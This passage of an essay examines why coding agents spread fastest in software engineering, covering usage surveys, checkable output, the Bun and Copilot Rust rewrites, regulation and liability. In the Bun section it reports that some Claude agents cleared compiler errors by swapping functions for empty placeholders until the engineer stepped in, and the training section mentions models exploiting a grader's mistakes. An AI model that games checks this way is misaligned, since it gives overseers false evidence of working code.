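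Usage data can also credit work to the wrong occupation, because the software that classifies conversations usually has only the text and not the user's job. Managers made up 23% of the respondents to Anthropic's survey, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks, so most of what managers do with Claude counts as some other occupation's work. Bick and colleagues found the same problem in data from several AI companies, where the design of computer systems and applications was one of the most inflated categories. Someone in marketing who asks a chatbot to build a web page, for example, may add to the apparent use of AI by programmers.

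Data from OpenAI give almost the opposite impression. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, studied organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces. Six months after the purchase, engineers and other technical staff made up about 11% of weekly users at the average organisation, and executives, founders and partners 9%. Analysts and marketing staff sent more messages than the average user at their firm.

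These are not adoption rates either, because Chatterji and colleagues did not know how many people each organisation employed in each role, and many users had no usable job title. Technical staff would be over-represented among users if they made up 5% of the workforce at these organisations, but under-represented if they made up 20%. The results also leave out anyone who uses an AI model through a personal account or another company's coding tool, as programmers may well do.

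### Chat and agents

The main questions in worker surveys do not distinguish chatbots from agents, so software's lead in using agents could be much larger than its lead over managers in using AI.

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of ChatGPT with use of Codex, an agent that began as a coding tool but can also draft documents and analyse data. In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with accounts through an organisation. Most users were therefore still not using agents, even at workplaces that paid for AI.

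That minority used Codex heavily. Among organisational users, Codex produced 63.3% of output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. Chatterji and colleagues had found that ChatGPT still produced the overwhelming majority of enterprise customers' tokens up to March 2026. Their sample excluded OpenAI's plan for smaller businesses, so the two results may not be fully comparable, but together they suggest a rapid shift in the spring. Token counts exaggerate how much work has moved to agents, though, because an agent generates text at every step of a long task, and nobody reads most of that text.

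Outside OpenAI, people still use Codex mainly for software. Johnston and colleagues grouped users by what they most often asked it to do and found them concentrated in software development, especially building whole applications. Other uses have grown faster since August 2025, but from a much smaller base. Codex was first available only through a command line, a text-only interface that programmers know well and most other people never use. Because the grouping is based on requests rather than jobs, an accountant who mostly asks Codex for scripts would also count as a developer.

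OpenAI's employees show that agents can spread well beyond programming. They have unlimited access, and almost all of them use Codex every week. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many.

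## How much is due to output that can be checked?

Checkable output probably explains much of why programmers hand whole tasks to coding agents, but little of why so many of them use AI at all. Programmers can test most code within minutes and undo a bad change almost as quickly, so they risk little by letting an agent try. AI companies use the same kinds of test to train their models, which is one reason the models became good at coding early. But managers and public relations specialists use AI nearly as widely as programmers do, even though work like a strategy memo can't be tested automatically.

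### The cost of catching a mistake

Programmers developed their checking tools long before AI could code, to catch their own mistakes. A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run, and reports an error if the code breaks the rules of the language. A type checker finds data of the wrong kind, such as a customer's name in a calculation that needs a price. Automated tests run the program on inputs for which the team knows the right answer. If a fault still gets through, the team can go back to an earlier version of the code using version control, which stores every change the team has saved to it.

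Coding agents run these checks themselves, so the programmer may not see the code until the obvious faults are gone. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which people working on open-source projects used coding agents. About 6% of the agents' actions were commands that build, test or run a program, roughly one for every three file changes.

Cheap checks matter because they change which tasks are worth delegating. A simple rule is to delegate when:

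labour saved > cost of checking + (chance of an undetected error × damage it would do)

The table applies the rule to a function with automated tests and to a legal brief, a written argument for a court. All the numbers are invented.

| | Tested function | Legal brief |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saved | 2 hours at $100 = $200 | 10 hours at $300 = $3,000 |
| Cost of checking | 15 minutes = $25 | 6 hours = $1,800 |
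| Chance of an undetected error | 3% | 3% |
| Damage from an undetected error | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Chance × damage | $30 | $1,500 |
| Gain from delegating | $200 − $55 = $145 | $3,000 − $3,300 = −$300 |

The programmer should delegate and the lawyer should not, even though they are equally likely to miss an error. Checking a brief takes most of the time needed to write it, because the lawyer has to read each case it cites and decide whether the case supports the argument. *Why Software Development Fell to AI First*, a blog post by an engineer with 35 years' experience, points out that software can check a brief's citations but not its reasoning. A missed error can also be harder to undo in law, because a lawyer may not get a second chance to make an argument, whereas a software team can reverse a faulty commit.

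If AI gets one in five of these tasks wrong and nobody checks the result, the expected damage from the function is 20% of $1,000, or $200, which cancels the whole saving. In this example, delegating the function saves money only because checking it is cheap.

Better models would help the lawyer more than the programmer. If the chance of an undetected error fell from 3% to 1%, delegating the brief would save $700, even though checking it would take as long as before. The programmer's gain would rise by only $20. Slow checking may therefore delay delegation in law without preventing it. Lawyers can also delegate the parts of a brief that they can check quickly, such as a search for relevant cases.

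The rule leaves out the price of the AI, which is usually small compared with wages. Baumann and colleagues put the median cost at $2.71 per 100 lines in sessions where an agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code.

Programmers tend to use AI more where they can catch its mistakes before they do harm. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, far more developers used AI to generate code in areas they already knew than to run live systems. Developers can spot mistakes quickly in areas they know, while a mistake in a live system can reach customers before anyone reverses it.

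Programmers throw away much of what agents produce. In SWE-chat, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote ended up in a commit. Agents replaced some of the rest, but people deleted about 30% of the total. Users of Claude Code, the most common agent in the data, interrupted it, corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about half of their requests. Yet over the eight months of data, the share of sessions in which agents wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. People can tolerate that many failures if each one takes them a minute, but a lawyer who had to find each failure by reading case law probably could not.

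The 59.4% comes from the September 2026 release of the data. The first release, in April, gave 44.3%, the figure Narayanan and Kapoor cite in their June essay. The increase may reflect better agents, but the sample also changed. It grew from 205 projects to 707, and the share of sessions with Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. The sample includes only developers who chose to install a session-logging tool made by the company Entire and to publish the logs, and about 16% of sessions come from Entire's own project. If a developer abandons everything an agent wrote, the session never enters the data, so the true share of surviving code is probably lower.

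A good deal of what people ask of agents is harder to check. In SWE-chat, 18% of prompts asked for an explanation of existing code, compared with 12% that asked for new code. No test can confirm that an explanation is right. In a quarter of sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves.

### Training on the same checks

AI companies can improve their models at coding through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For code, the program can score attempts by running automated tests, so a company can score millions of them without anyone reading them. To train a model on legal briefs in the same way, the company would have to pay lawyers to grade them or train a second model to predict the lawyers' grades. If it used a second model, training might reward briefs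 that exploit that model's mistakes instead of better briefs.

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this kind of training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company scored answers to coding problems by running them on test cases, and answers to mathematical problems by comparing the final result with the correct one. One of its models learned from these scores without first studying worked examples. The share of problems it solved at the first attempt in a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

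This gives checkable work a second advantage. Even a programmer who never writes a test benefits from a model trained on millions of problems whose solutions were tested. Lawyers benefit too, but only as far as skill at coding and mathematics carries over to legal reasoning.

However, practice problems are tidier than real work. The usual benchmarks for coding agents give complete instructions at the start and use tests to decide whether the agent succeeded. *RealSWE* (2026) analysed the opening requests from 718 SWE-chat sessions and found that most were casual commands. An agent that does well on the benchmarks can still misinterpret a vague request.

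### Rewriting programs that already work

A working program is an unusually complete standard for an agent to meet, because it gives the expected output for any input. Several of the largest jobs that agents completed in 2026 were rewrites of existing programs in another programming language. Software companies used to avoid such projects. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) cites a famous 2000 essay in which the programmer Joel Spolsky called rewriting from scratch the worst strategic mistake a software company could make.

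The best-documented rewrite is of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage the computer's memory by hand. Mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes. But Sumner estimated that translating the 535,496 lines of Zig would take three engineers about a year. In May 2026, he did it in 11 days with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

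Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes starting with a three-hour discussion with Claude about how to express Bun's Zig code in Rust, which Claude turned into a written guide. After a trial on three files, Claude translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers did not see the first copy's reasoning, and Sumner had told them to assume the code was wrong.

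None of the new code worked at this stage. At one point the Rust compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and Sumner used the list to divide work among the agents. Once the program ran, Bun's existing tests became the standard it had to meet. They contain over a million checks and are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so they worked on the new version without translation. The number of failing test files fell from 972 on the first full run to 23 two days later. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six computer platforms in use, after confirming that the agents had not skipped any.

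The project still needed human supervision in addition to the checks. When Sumner told the agents to make the code compile, some got rid of the errors by replacing the functions that caused them with empty placeholders. Sumner noticed and stopped this by changing the reviewers' instructions.

The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It introduced 19 known faults that the tests missed, mostly where similar-looking code behaves differently in the two languages. All 19 have since been fixed. In one case, Rust left an instruction out of the version for users but kept it in the version for developers, so a feature failed only for users. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

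Sumner, who works for Anthropic, used a model that the company had not yet released. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and stood to benefit from a success story, but it also took a risk on the result, because Claude Code has run on the new version since June.

Few projects are as well prepared for an AI rewrite as Bun. Gergely writes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a rewrite needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough set of tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work. The article also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who found that the model Sumner used was best at "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions".

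GitHub more gradually rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust one component at a time over about three and a half months. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team used 128 pull requests, and Engineer's Codex counts 135 releases along the way. Any fault could therefore show up in use while the latest change was still small enough for the team to find the cause.

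Stephen Toub led the work of moving GitHub's Copilot runtime to Rust. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), he reports that it took about $120,000 of AI use and roughly three weeks of his own time, and estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. GitHub advertised the result as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because colleagues reviewed the code and built the connections to other programs. But no person read all 800,000 lines, so the team relied on automated tests for much of its confidence in the code.

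Hobbyists have had similar success with video games. Decompilation means reconstructing source code from a finished program, often so that an old game can run on new machines. Volunteers used to spend years on a single game, but Koebler (2026) reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that AI now does this easily. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits agents because a computer can compare the result with the original game.

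AI made decompiling games so easy that it disrupted the hobby. In October 2026, decomp.dev, a site that tracks decompilation projects, announced that it was closing. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes the site as saying that AI had "broken the community aspect". Kicevski's *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (2026) adds that the site will keep tracking existing projects on their own pages. Hobbyists adopted AI quickly with no employer telling them to, which is some evidence that checkable output can be enough without that pressure.

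New software has no such standard, but agents can still write a lot of it. OpenAI described an internal project that began with no human-written code and reached about a million lines in five months, with three engineers directing Codex. Sumner's rewrite added about the same number of lines in 11 days with one engineer, roughly 40 times as many per engineer per day. Some of the difference comes from the models, since OpenAI's project began with GPT-5, which is older than the model Sumner used. Some also comes from the work, because OpenAI's engineers had to decide what the program should do, while Bun's tests already specified most of its behaviour.

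Most old software falls between the two. It works, but its tests may be poor and nobody may remember why it behaves as it does. Microsoft advertised a job with the goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code", which *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls dangerously naive. Sumner's rewrite went faster than that, so the speed is possible. But the critic was thinking of government and bank systems with several million lines, few of which are likely to have tests as thorough as Bun's.

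Agents can help fill the gap by writing tests for the old program. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that runs the old and new versions on identical inputs and compares the results. It also plants faults in the code to check whether the tests catch them. These checks give the user some idea of how likely an undetected error is, the hardest number in the delegation rule to estimate.

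### What the tests miss

Code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of the passing code was good enough to merge as it stood. Common problems were missing tests, untidy formatting and poor general quality, which make a program harder to maintain. Newer models probably do better, but testing what a program does still cannot show whether other programmers will understand it.

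Security is another weak point, because tests usually check that a program does what it should, not that an attacker can't make it do something else. Baumann and colleagues scanned each commit with Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns. Commits written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 such patterns per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.12 for people working alone and 0.15 for people and agents together. The rate for agents was about four times the rate for people working alone, and in the April data it was nine times.

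Not every pattern that Semgrep finds is a real weakness, and people who leave everything to an agent may also build riskier kinds of program. But Semgrep found these patterns automatically, so the developers could have found them too. Such faults remain partly because people do not run the checks available to them.

Other requirements never appear in the code. Osmani (2026) warns in *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* that old systems depend on unwritten knowledge and on the expectations of other teams. An agent that has only the code may make a change that passes the tests but breaks another department's work. Engineer's Codex similarly says that agents tend to miss an old program's hidden behaviour when they rewrite it.

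Tests also can't show that a team is building the right thing. They can confirm that a button works, but not that customers want it. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into three layers, and easy checking therefore speeds up mainly the middle one, building the software. Someone still has to review the code for whatever the tests miss, which limits how much finished software a team can produce.

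### Does the explanation work outside software?

Mathematics is a useful comparison because a computer can check a proof. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician writes each step precisely enough for a program to confirm that it follows from the earlier ones. If easy checking drives adoption, mathematicians should have taken up AI quickly, and those who work with proof checkers should use it most.

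Mathematicians have taken up AI quickly. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). It is much less clear that proof checkers contributed to this. Authors might disclose help with finding references, polishing the prose or proving the main theorem, and none of these requires a proof checker such as Lean.

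Even papers written by AI often lack a proof that a machine can check. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Experts had to check the rest by reading the arguments, which is slow. If most papers that disclose AI use also lack proof code, many mathematicians adopted AI without an easy way to check its work.

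Mathematics therefore supports the argument about training better than the argument about users. Companies could train models on problems with known answers, and the models became very good at mathematics. Mathematicians then used them, whether or not they could check the results by machine. Comparing branches of mathematics would be a sharper test, because Lean's library of definitions covers some branches well and others hardly at all. If AI use were equally common in both groups, easy checking by users would matter less than the rule suggests.

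Bookkeeping also has automatic checks, since accounts must balance and match the bank's records. Yet clerical workers, the group that includes bookkeepers in US statistics, use AI less than researchers had predicted from the tasks in their jobs. Most clerical workers are not bookkeepers, so this is weak evidence that checkable output is not enough if other conditions are missing.

The timing in software fits the explanation better. Autocomplete left the time-consuming job of checking to the programmer. Agents that could run the checks themselves spread from early 2025, and programmers then began to hand over much more of their work. The existence of compilers, automated tests and version control cannot explain why adoption took off when it did, because they were standard long before 2022. The models were also improving as agents spread, so the agents' ability to check their own work may explain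 only part of the increase.

Software has other advantages that are hard to separate from checkable output. *Why Software Development Fell to AI First* lists several, including that models can learn from billions of lines of public code and that programs are text, which is what language models produce. *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, another blog post, adds that the people who build the models are programmers, so they notice every failure in a coding tool and have a personal reason to fix it. Mathematics partly shares the first two advantages, since it has many public papers, so they could explain its rapid adoption of AI instead of checking.

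## How much is due to light regulation?

Light regulation probably explains little of why so many programmers use AI, because people in heavily regulated work use it nearly as widely. In early 2026, 72% of US doctors in one survey used AI for at least one purpose in their practice. In another survey, about 80% of people who develop software for devices, including medical equipment and vehicles, used AI tools. Regulation has more effect on whether professionals can use AI's work without checking it, and whether companies can sell that work directly to the public.

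### What most programmers can do without

In most countries, anyone may write and sell software without a licence, while doctors and lawyers need one and can lose it for breaking their profession's code of conduct. New drugs and many medical devices need a regulator's approval before release, but an ordinary app doesn't, so a team can release a change on the day an AI agent writes it.

Software companies have also traditionally avoided paying for much of the damage caused by faults in their products. Their licences usually say that the company doesn't promise the program will work, and limit what it owes if the program fails. The MIT License, one of the most common for open-source code, provides the program "as is" and excludes all liability. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and courts do not enforce every disclaimer, especially where someone is hurt. Doctors, however, generally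 can't avoid malpractice claims by having patients agree to similar terms.

A disclaimer changes the delegation rule from the previous section, because a company counts only the damage it will have to pay for. In that section's example, AI saved $200 of labour on a function, checking cost $25, and an error that reached users did $1,000 of damage. Errors reached users 3% of the time with checking and 20% without. Suppose the company bears only a fifth of the damage and its customers bear the rest.

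| | Company bears all the damage | Company bears a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from delegating and checking | $200 − $25 − $30 = $145 | $200 − $25 − $6 = $169 |
| Gain from delegating without checking | $200 − $200 = $0 | $200 − $40 = $160 |
| Reward for checking | $145 | $9 |

The disclaimer makes delegation only slightly more attractive, but it removes most of the reason to check the code. If the real numbers are similar to these, weak liability does more to explain why careless AI code reaches users than why programmers use AI.

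Licensing is also a poor guide to which occupations use AI. In Bick and colleagues' ranking, personal financial advisers, most of whom need a licence or must register with a regulator, rank level with software developers. Receptionists, who need no licence, are near the bottom.

### Law: who may give advice

Legal services are the best-documented case of rules slowing the adoption of AI. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) first discusses US laws against the unauthorised practice of law, which forbid anyone without a licence to apply legal knowledge to another person's circumstances. In some states, doing so is a felony.

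The rules can prevent people who are sued over a debt from getting simple legal help. More than 70% of Americans sued over a debt lose because they never respond, although many of the suits have no merit. New York lets defendants respond by ticking boxes on a form, but the options include "laches", the defence that the other side waited too long to sue. Upsolve, a nonprofit, trained volunteers to help people fill in the form and asked a federal court to protect them from prosecution. The court agreed, but an appeals court overturned the decision. An AI system could easily give the same help, but its provider would run the same legal risk.

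LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal documents, has faced claims of unauthorized practice of law in Missouri, North Carolina, California and New Jersey over 13 years. It survived but had to compensate customers and change how it worked. The National Center for State Courts' policy paper *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* also describes differences between states' rules as a significant barrier to wide use of AI legal tools.

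Programming doesn't require a licence. Someone who has never programmed can ask an agent for a working app, and the agent's developer won't be sued for unlicensed practice.

But these laws mainly restrict people who are not lawyers. A licensed lawyer may use AI for research and drafting but is responsible to the court for everything in the filing, including any case the AI invented. The licensing rules therefore can't explain why lawyers would delegate less of their own work than programmers do. The effort of checking the AI's output is a better explanation.

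Curl and colleagues' other two obstacles are competition between lawyers and the limited speed of judges and clients. These are not licensing rules either, and they give lawyers little reason to avoid AI. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more motions and demand more documents, each case takes more legal work and the client saves nothing. That would probably speed up adoption, since no firm would want to be the side without AI. Judges and clients need time to read and decide, which limits how much faster a case can go.

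Barton notes in *The Future of American Legal Tech* that legal technology has boomed in the US even though its market for legal services is among the most tightly regulated in the world, which is a puzzle for anyone who blames regulation for slow diffusion. Arizona and Utah offer a rough test of how much the rules matter. Most states let only lawyers own law firms, which keeps out investors who might pay for new technology. Arizona dropped that restriction, and the number of businesses authorised under its new rules rose from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025, according to Curl and colleagues. Utah also experimented with looser rules but later made it harder to qualify, and its number fell from 39 to 11. The rules clearly affect who enters the market, but these figures count businesses of every kind, some of which may make little use of AI.

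Simple legal work may get cheaper even under the present rules. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, described a friend who had a chatbot prepare a legal document and then paid a licensed lawyer only to review it, for a fraction of the usual fee. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they expect AI to lower the cost of tasks like drafting a will, where there is no opponent.

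### Software that has to be certified

Some programmers work under strict rules, so we can compare similar work under different regulation. Software for aircraft usually follows a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance, *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, recognises both, along with DO-330, a companion standard for the tools programmers use. The main safety standards are ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62304 for software in medical devices. These standards generally require a team to document what the software must do and to keep evidence that it does it.

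If light regulation were the main reason AI spread quickly in software engineering, developers of heavily regulated software should use AI far less than other developers. The available survey suggests that they don't. RunSafe, a security company, surveyed people who develop embedded software, which runs inside devices, and 80.5% of them used AI tools, according to Smart Industry's *AI is well out of experimental stages and into embedded operational reality*. That is not far below the 90% of software professionals in Google's *State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), the full report of the DORA survey.

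The RunSafe figure is probably too high. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* reports that the other 20% or so were all evaluating AI, and nobody reported avoiding it. A random sample of engineers would almost certainly include some who avoid it, so the survey may have missed them or screened them out. RunSafe also sells protection for embedded software, so it benefits if people think AI code is everywhere. And "embedded" includes a lot of software that no safety regulator inspects, such as that in a coffee machine.

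The survey gives less information about how much of the work AI does. About half the respondents called their use moderate, and over a quarter called it extensive. The share who said they had put AI-generated code into finished products, 83.5%, is higher than the share who said they use AI tools, so the two questions may have covered different people or periods.

Certification rules generally let a team use AI but not rely on its output unchecked. In aviation, a team can skip checking a tool's output only if the tool is "qualified", meaning there is formal evidence that the team can trust it. AI tools are hard to qualify because the same request can produce different code each time. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a workshop on using Linux where safety matters, concludes that "we need a human in the loop" until the standard changes. EASA similarly says, in a paper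 on its approach to AI, that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but that it does if people rely on the output without that check.

AI still saves time for programmers under these rules, but it shortens the whole job much less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ordinary function takes two hours to write and half an hour to check, while one for an aircraft takes two hours to write and eight to check and document. If AI did all the writing, the ordinary function would take 80% less time and the aircraft function only 20% less. Both programmers would save two hours, so both have a reason to use AI, but an aircraft maker would notice much less change in how fast it finished its software.

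A trial in the car industry shows how AI use can adapt to such rules. In *Generation and Verification*, Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for AUMOVIO, which makes automotive software. Every code change there must pass review, match a written requirement and meet industry coding rules. The assistant could write code, edit it, or check it against a simplified set of those rules. Nine developers tried it on real projects for two weeks and reported using the checking tool most, including on code they had written themselves.

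The trial was small, and most of the researchers worked for Amazon, which sells the cloud services that the assistant runs on. It also shows that the effect of rules is hard to isolate. General-purpose models have seen little automotive code, and Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a study in which popular chatbots produced no code that met one of the industry's main standards unless asked to. So car companies might be slow to adopt AI coding tools even without regulation. On the other hand, because of the rules, AUMOVIO had a written requirement for each function, which the researchers gave to the model. An agent working on an ordinary company's code often has to guess what the code is supposed to do.

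The rules for AI tools may soon become clearer. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on how to classify and qualify AI tools. If regulators accept that procedure and certified teams start handing whole tasks to agents, the old rules had probably been stopping them. If regulators accept it and little changes, the cause is more likely to be the models or the engineers' own caution.

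Banks are also closely supervised, but they have not waited for their regulators to catch up on AI. Retail Banker International reports a study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which more than 80% of financial firms used AI and 52% were experimenting with agents. Of the 130 regulators in the study, 48% were still exploring AI or not engaged with it. The study covered every use of AI, from fraud detection to customer service, so it is weak evidence about programmers at banks.

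### Doctors' paperwork and doctors' diagnoses

Medicine has strict licensing, device approval and malpractice suits, yet a majority of doctors in one survey reported using AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that this included tasks such as transcribing notes, while the share who used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis had risen only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. They credited malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation with preventing irresponsible use.

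It is doubtful that even a majority of doctors used AI in 2024. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025) reported the American Medical Association's (AMA) figure of 66%. The AMA's next survey shows that this figure included 18% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered, and only 48% who could name a use.

That survey, the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), went to doctors in January and early February. The headline figure is now 81%, and 72% of respondents could name at least one use.

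| Use of AI | Doctors in 2024 | Doctors in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Summaries of patients' charts | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Help with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

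Help with diagnosis was the least common of these uses in 2026, which fits the idea that regulation slows the riskiest tasks. But at 17% it was only just behind translation and draft replies, and since 2024 it had grown proportionally faster than billing and visit notes, which carry less risk for patients. The two fastest-growing uses both involve summarising long documents, which chatbots do well. How good AI is at a task and how much time it saves may therefore matter as much as regulation.

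The figures also don't show how much doctors rely on AI. A doctor who reads an AI summary of the standards of care before choosing a treatment is using AI in a medical decision, even if the survey counts that as research. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion once a month counts the same as one who asks about every patient.

Doctors say that some kinds of regulation would make them more willing to use AI. When asked to rank seven possible actions by regulators, they put clear rules on liability first on average. They currently can't be sure who would pay if they followed bad advice from an AI tool or ignored good advice. About 88% also said it was important that a trusted body had confirmed that a tool was safe and effective. These answers are weak evidence of what doctors would actually do. Still, few doctors have time to test a diagnostic tool on thousands of scans, so they may need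 someone else's approval before they can trust it. Programmers have much less need for such approval, because they can try a coding tool themselves in an afternoon.

Radiology, the reading of medical scans, suggests that people overestimate how much regulation explains. Narayanan observed that radiologists adopted AI enthusiastically and their numbers kept growing, though he knew of no task at which they still outperformed AI. Second Thoughts' *Short Takes #2* offers four possible reasons. Real use may be confined to a few hospitals, radiologists may do valuable work that no study has measured, regulation and resistance to change may protect their jobs, or cheaper scans may lead to more scans. *Short Takes #2* says all four probably play a part but ranks regulation only third in importance.

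It is also hard to separate the effect of a rule from the caution that led to it. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes about 50 systems that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testing can miss, and they treat regulation as one way to enforce the limits that safety requires. If they are right, repealing the rules would speed up adoption less than the rules' critics expect, because many hospitals and courts would still be careful.

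### Europe is making software companies more liable

Two European Union laws will soon regulate ordinary software more strictly. One of them, the revised Product Liability Directive, applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software. People harmed by a program will be able to claim compensation if they show that it was defective and caused the harm. They won't have to show that the company was careless, and licence terms can't remove their right to claim.

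The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, not purely financial losses. Only individuals can claim, so a business whose accounting software fails still depends on its contract. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for most software and devices that connect to a network or to other devices. It leaves out most purely online services, as well as cars, aircraft and medical devices that have their own rules. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report security flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From December 11, 2027, they will also have to design products securely and fix flaws after sale. Most companies will be able to certify their own products, so the process will still be much less demanding than approval for a medical device.

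Neither law restricts the use of AI to write code. The directive makes companies pay for more of the harm their faults cause, which moves them from the right-hand column of the liability table towards the left, where delegating is still profitable but skipping the check is not. European companies would then keep using coding agents but check the results more carefully. Security scans like those by Baumann and colleagues, which found more insecure patterns in agents' code than in people's, could help test this. If weak liability is part of the reason for that gap, the gap should shrink in commercial products sold in Europe and stay wider in the hobby projects that both laws exempt.

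## How much is due to the users, the vendors and the employers?

Programmers took up coding agents early largely because the agents worked with tools and habits they already had. Knowing how to program helps people start using an agent but seems to make little difference to whether they succeed with it. Employers' targets inflated how much AI some developers used in early 2026, but probably not how many developers used it. The effect of low prices is harder to judge, because many heavy users did not start paying by usage until 2026.

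### Why agents suited programmers

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962 and later editions), the sociologist Everett Rogers named five attributes that affect how fast an innovation spreads, and estimated that they explain 49 to 87% of the variation in speed. The attributes describe how potential users see an innovation, which can differ from how well it works. The table applies them to a programmer and an office worker who each try a coding agent that runs in a command line, as Codex originally did.

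| Attribute | Meaning | Programmer | Office worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | How much better it seems than the old way | Some jobs take hours instead of days | Large for jobs that a script can do, unclear for the rest |
| Compatibility | How well it fits existing habits, needs and values | Works on the files, tests and version control already in use | Work is spread across emails, documents and meetings |
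| Complexity | How hard it seems to understand and use | The command line is familiar | The command line is one more thing to learn |
| Trialability | How easily people can try it on a small scale | One task on a separate branch, easy to discard | A sent email or a changed customer record is harder to undo |
| Observability | How easily others can see the results | Colleagues read the code in review | Results often stay in private files |

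A list this flexible can explain almost any success after the fact, but here it also explains a difference between two AI products. Anyone can learn to use a chatbot in minutes, and programmers are only slightly more likely than managers to use AI at all. Command-line agents are easy mainly for programmers, whose lead over managers in using agents is probably much larger.

Many programmers think AI helps them. Business Insider's *Inside AI’s Transformation of Software Engineering Jobs* (2026) describes Amy Surrett, an engineer who had Claude Code build a payment feature in January. It took just over an hour, and she thought doing it by hand would have taken two or three days. She estimated that AI wrote 80 to 90% of her code by June, up from 5 to 10% a year earlier.

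Surveys are less encouraging. Atlassian, which sells software for managing development work, found that the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week with AI fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Most developers already used AI in 2025, so new users who gained little can't explain a drop that large. The surveys in the two years may have reached different people, or developers may have started to count the time they spend correcting AI's work. But if the drop is real, developers used AI more while reporting smaller savings, so time saved can't be the only reason for their growing use.

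In *Developers in the Age of AI*, Looi and Quinn (2026) applied Rogers's theory to a survey of 147 professional developers. Those who found AI tools easy to use, and who already used them often and for many tasks, were more likely to plan to increase their use. Concern about security was a moderate barrier. Looi and Quinn describe a cycle in which frequent use makes people see more benefit, which leads to more use. That is plausible, but a single survey can't show whether developers used the tools often before or after they saw the benefit.

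### Do people need to know how to program?

Quantitative social scientists are a good group for testing this because many of them write code to analyse data but aren't professional programmers. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81% of the 1,260 surveyed in February and March 2026 had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% regularly used a coding agent.

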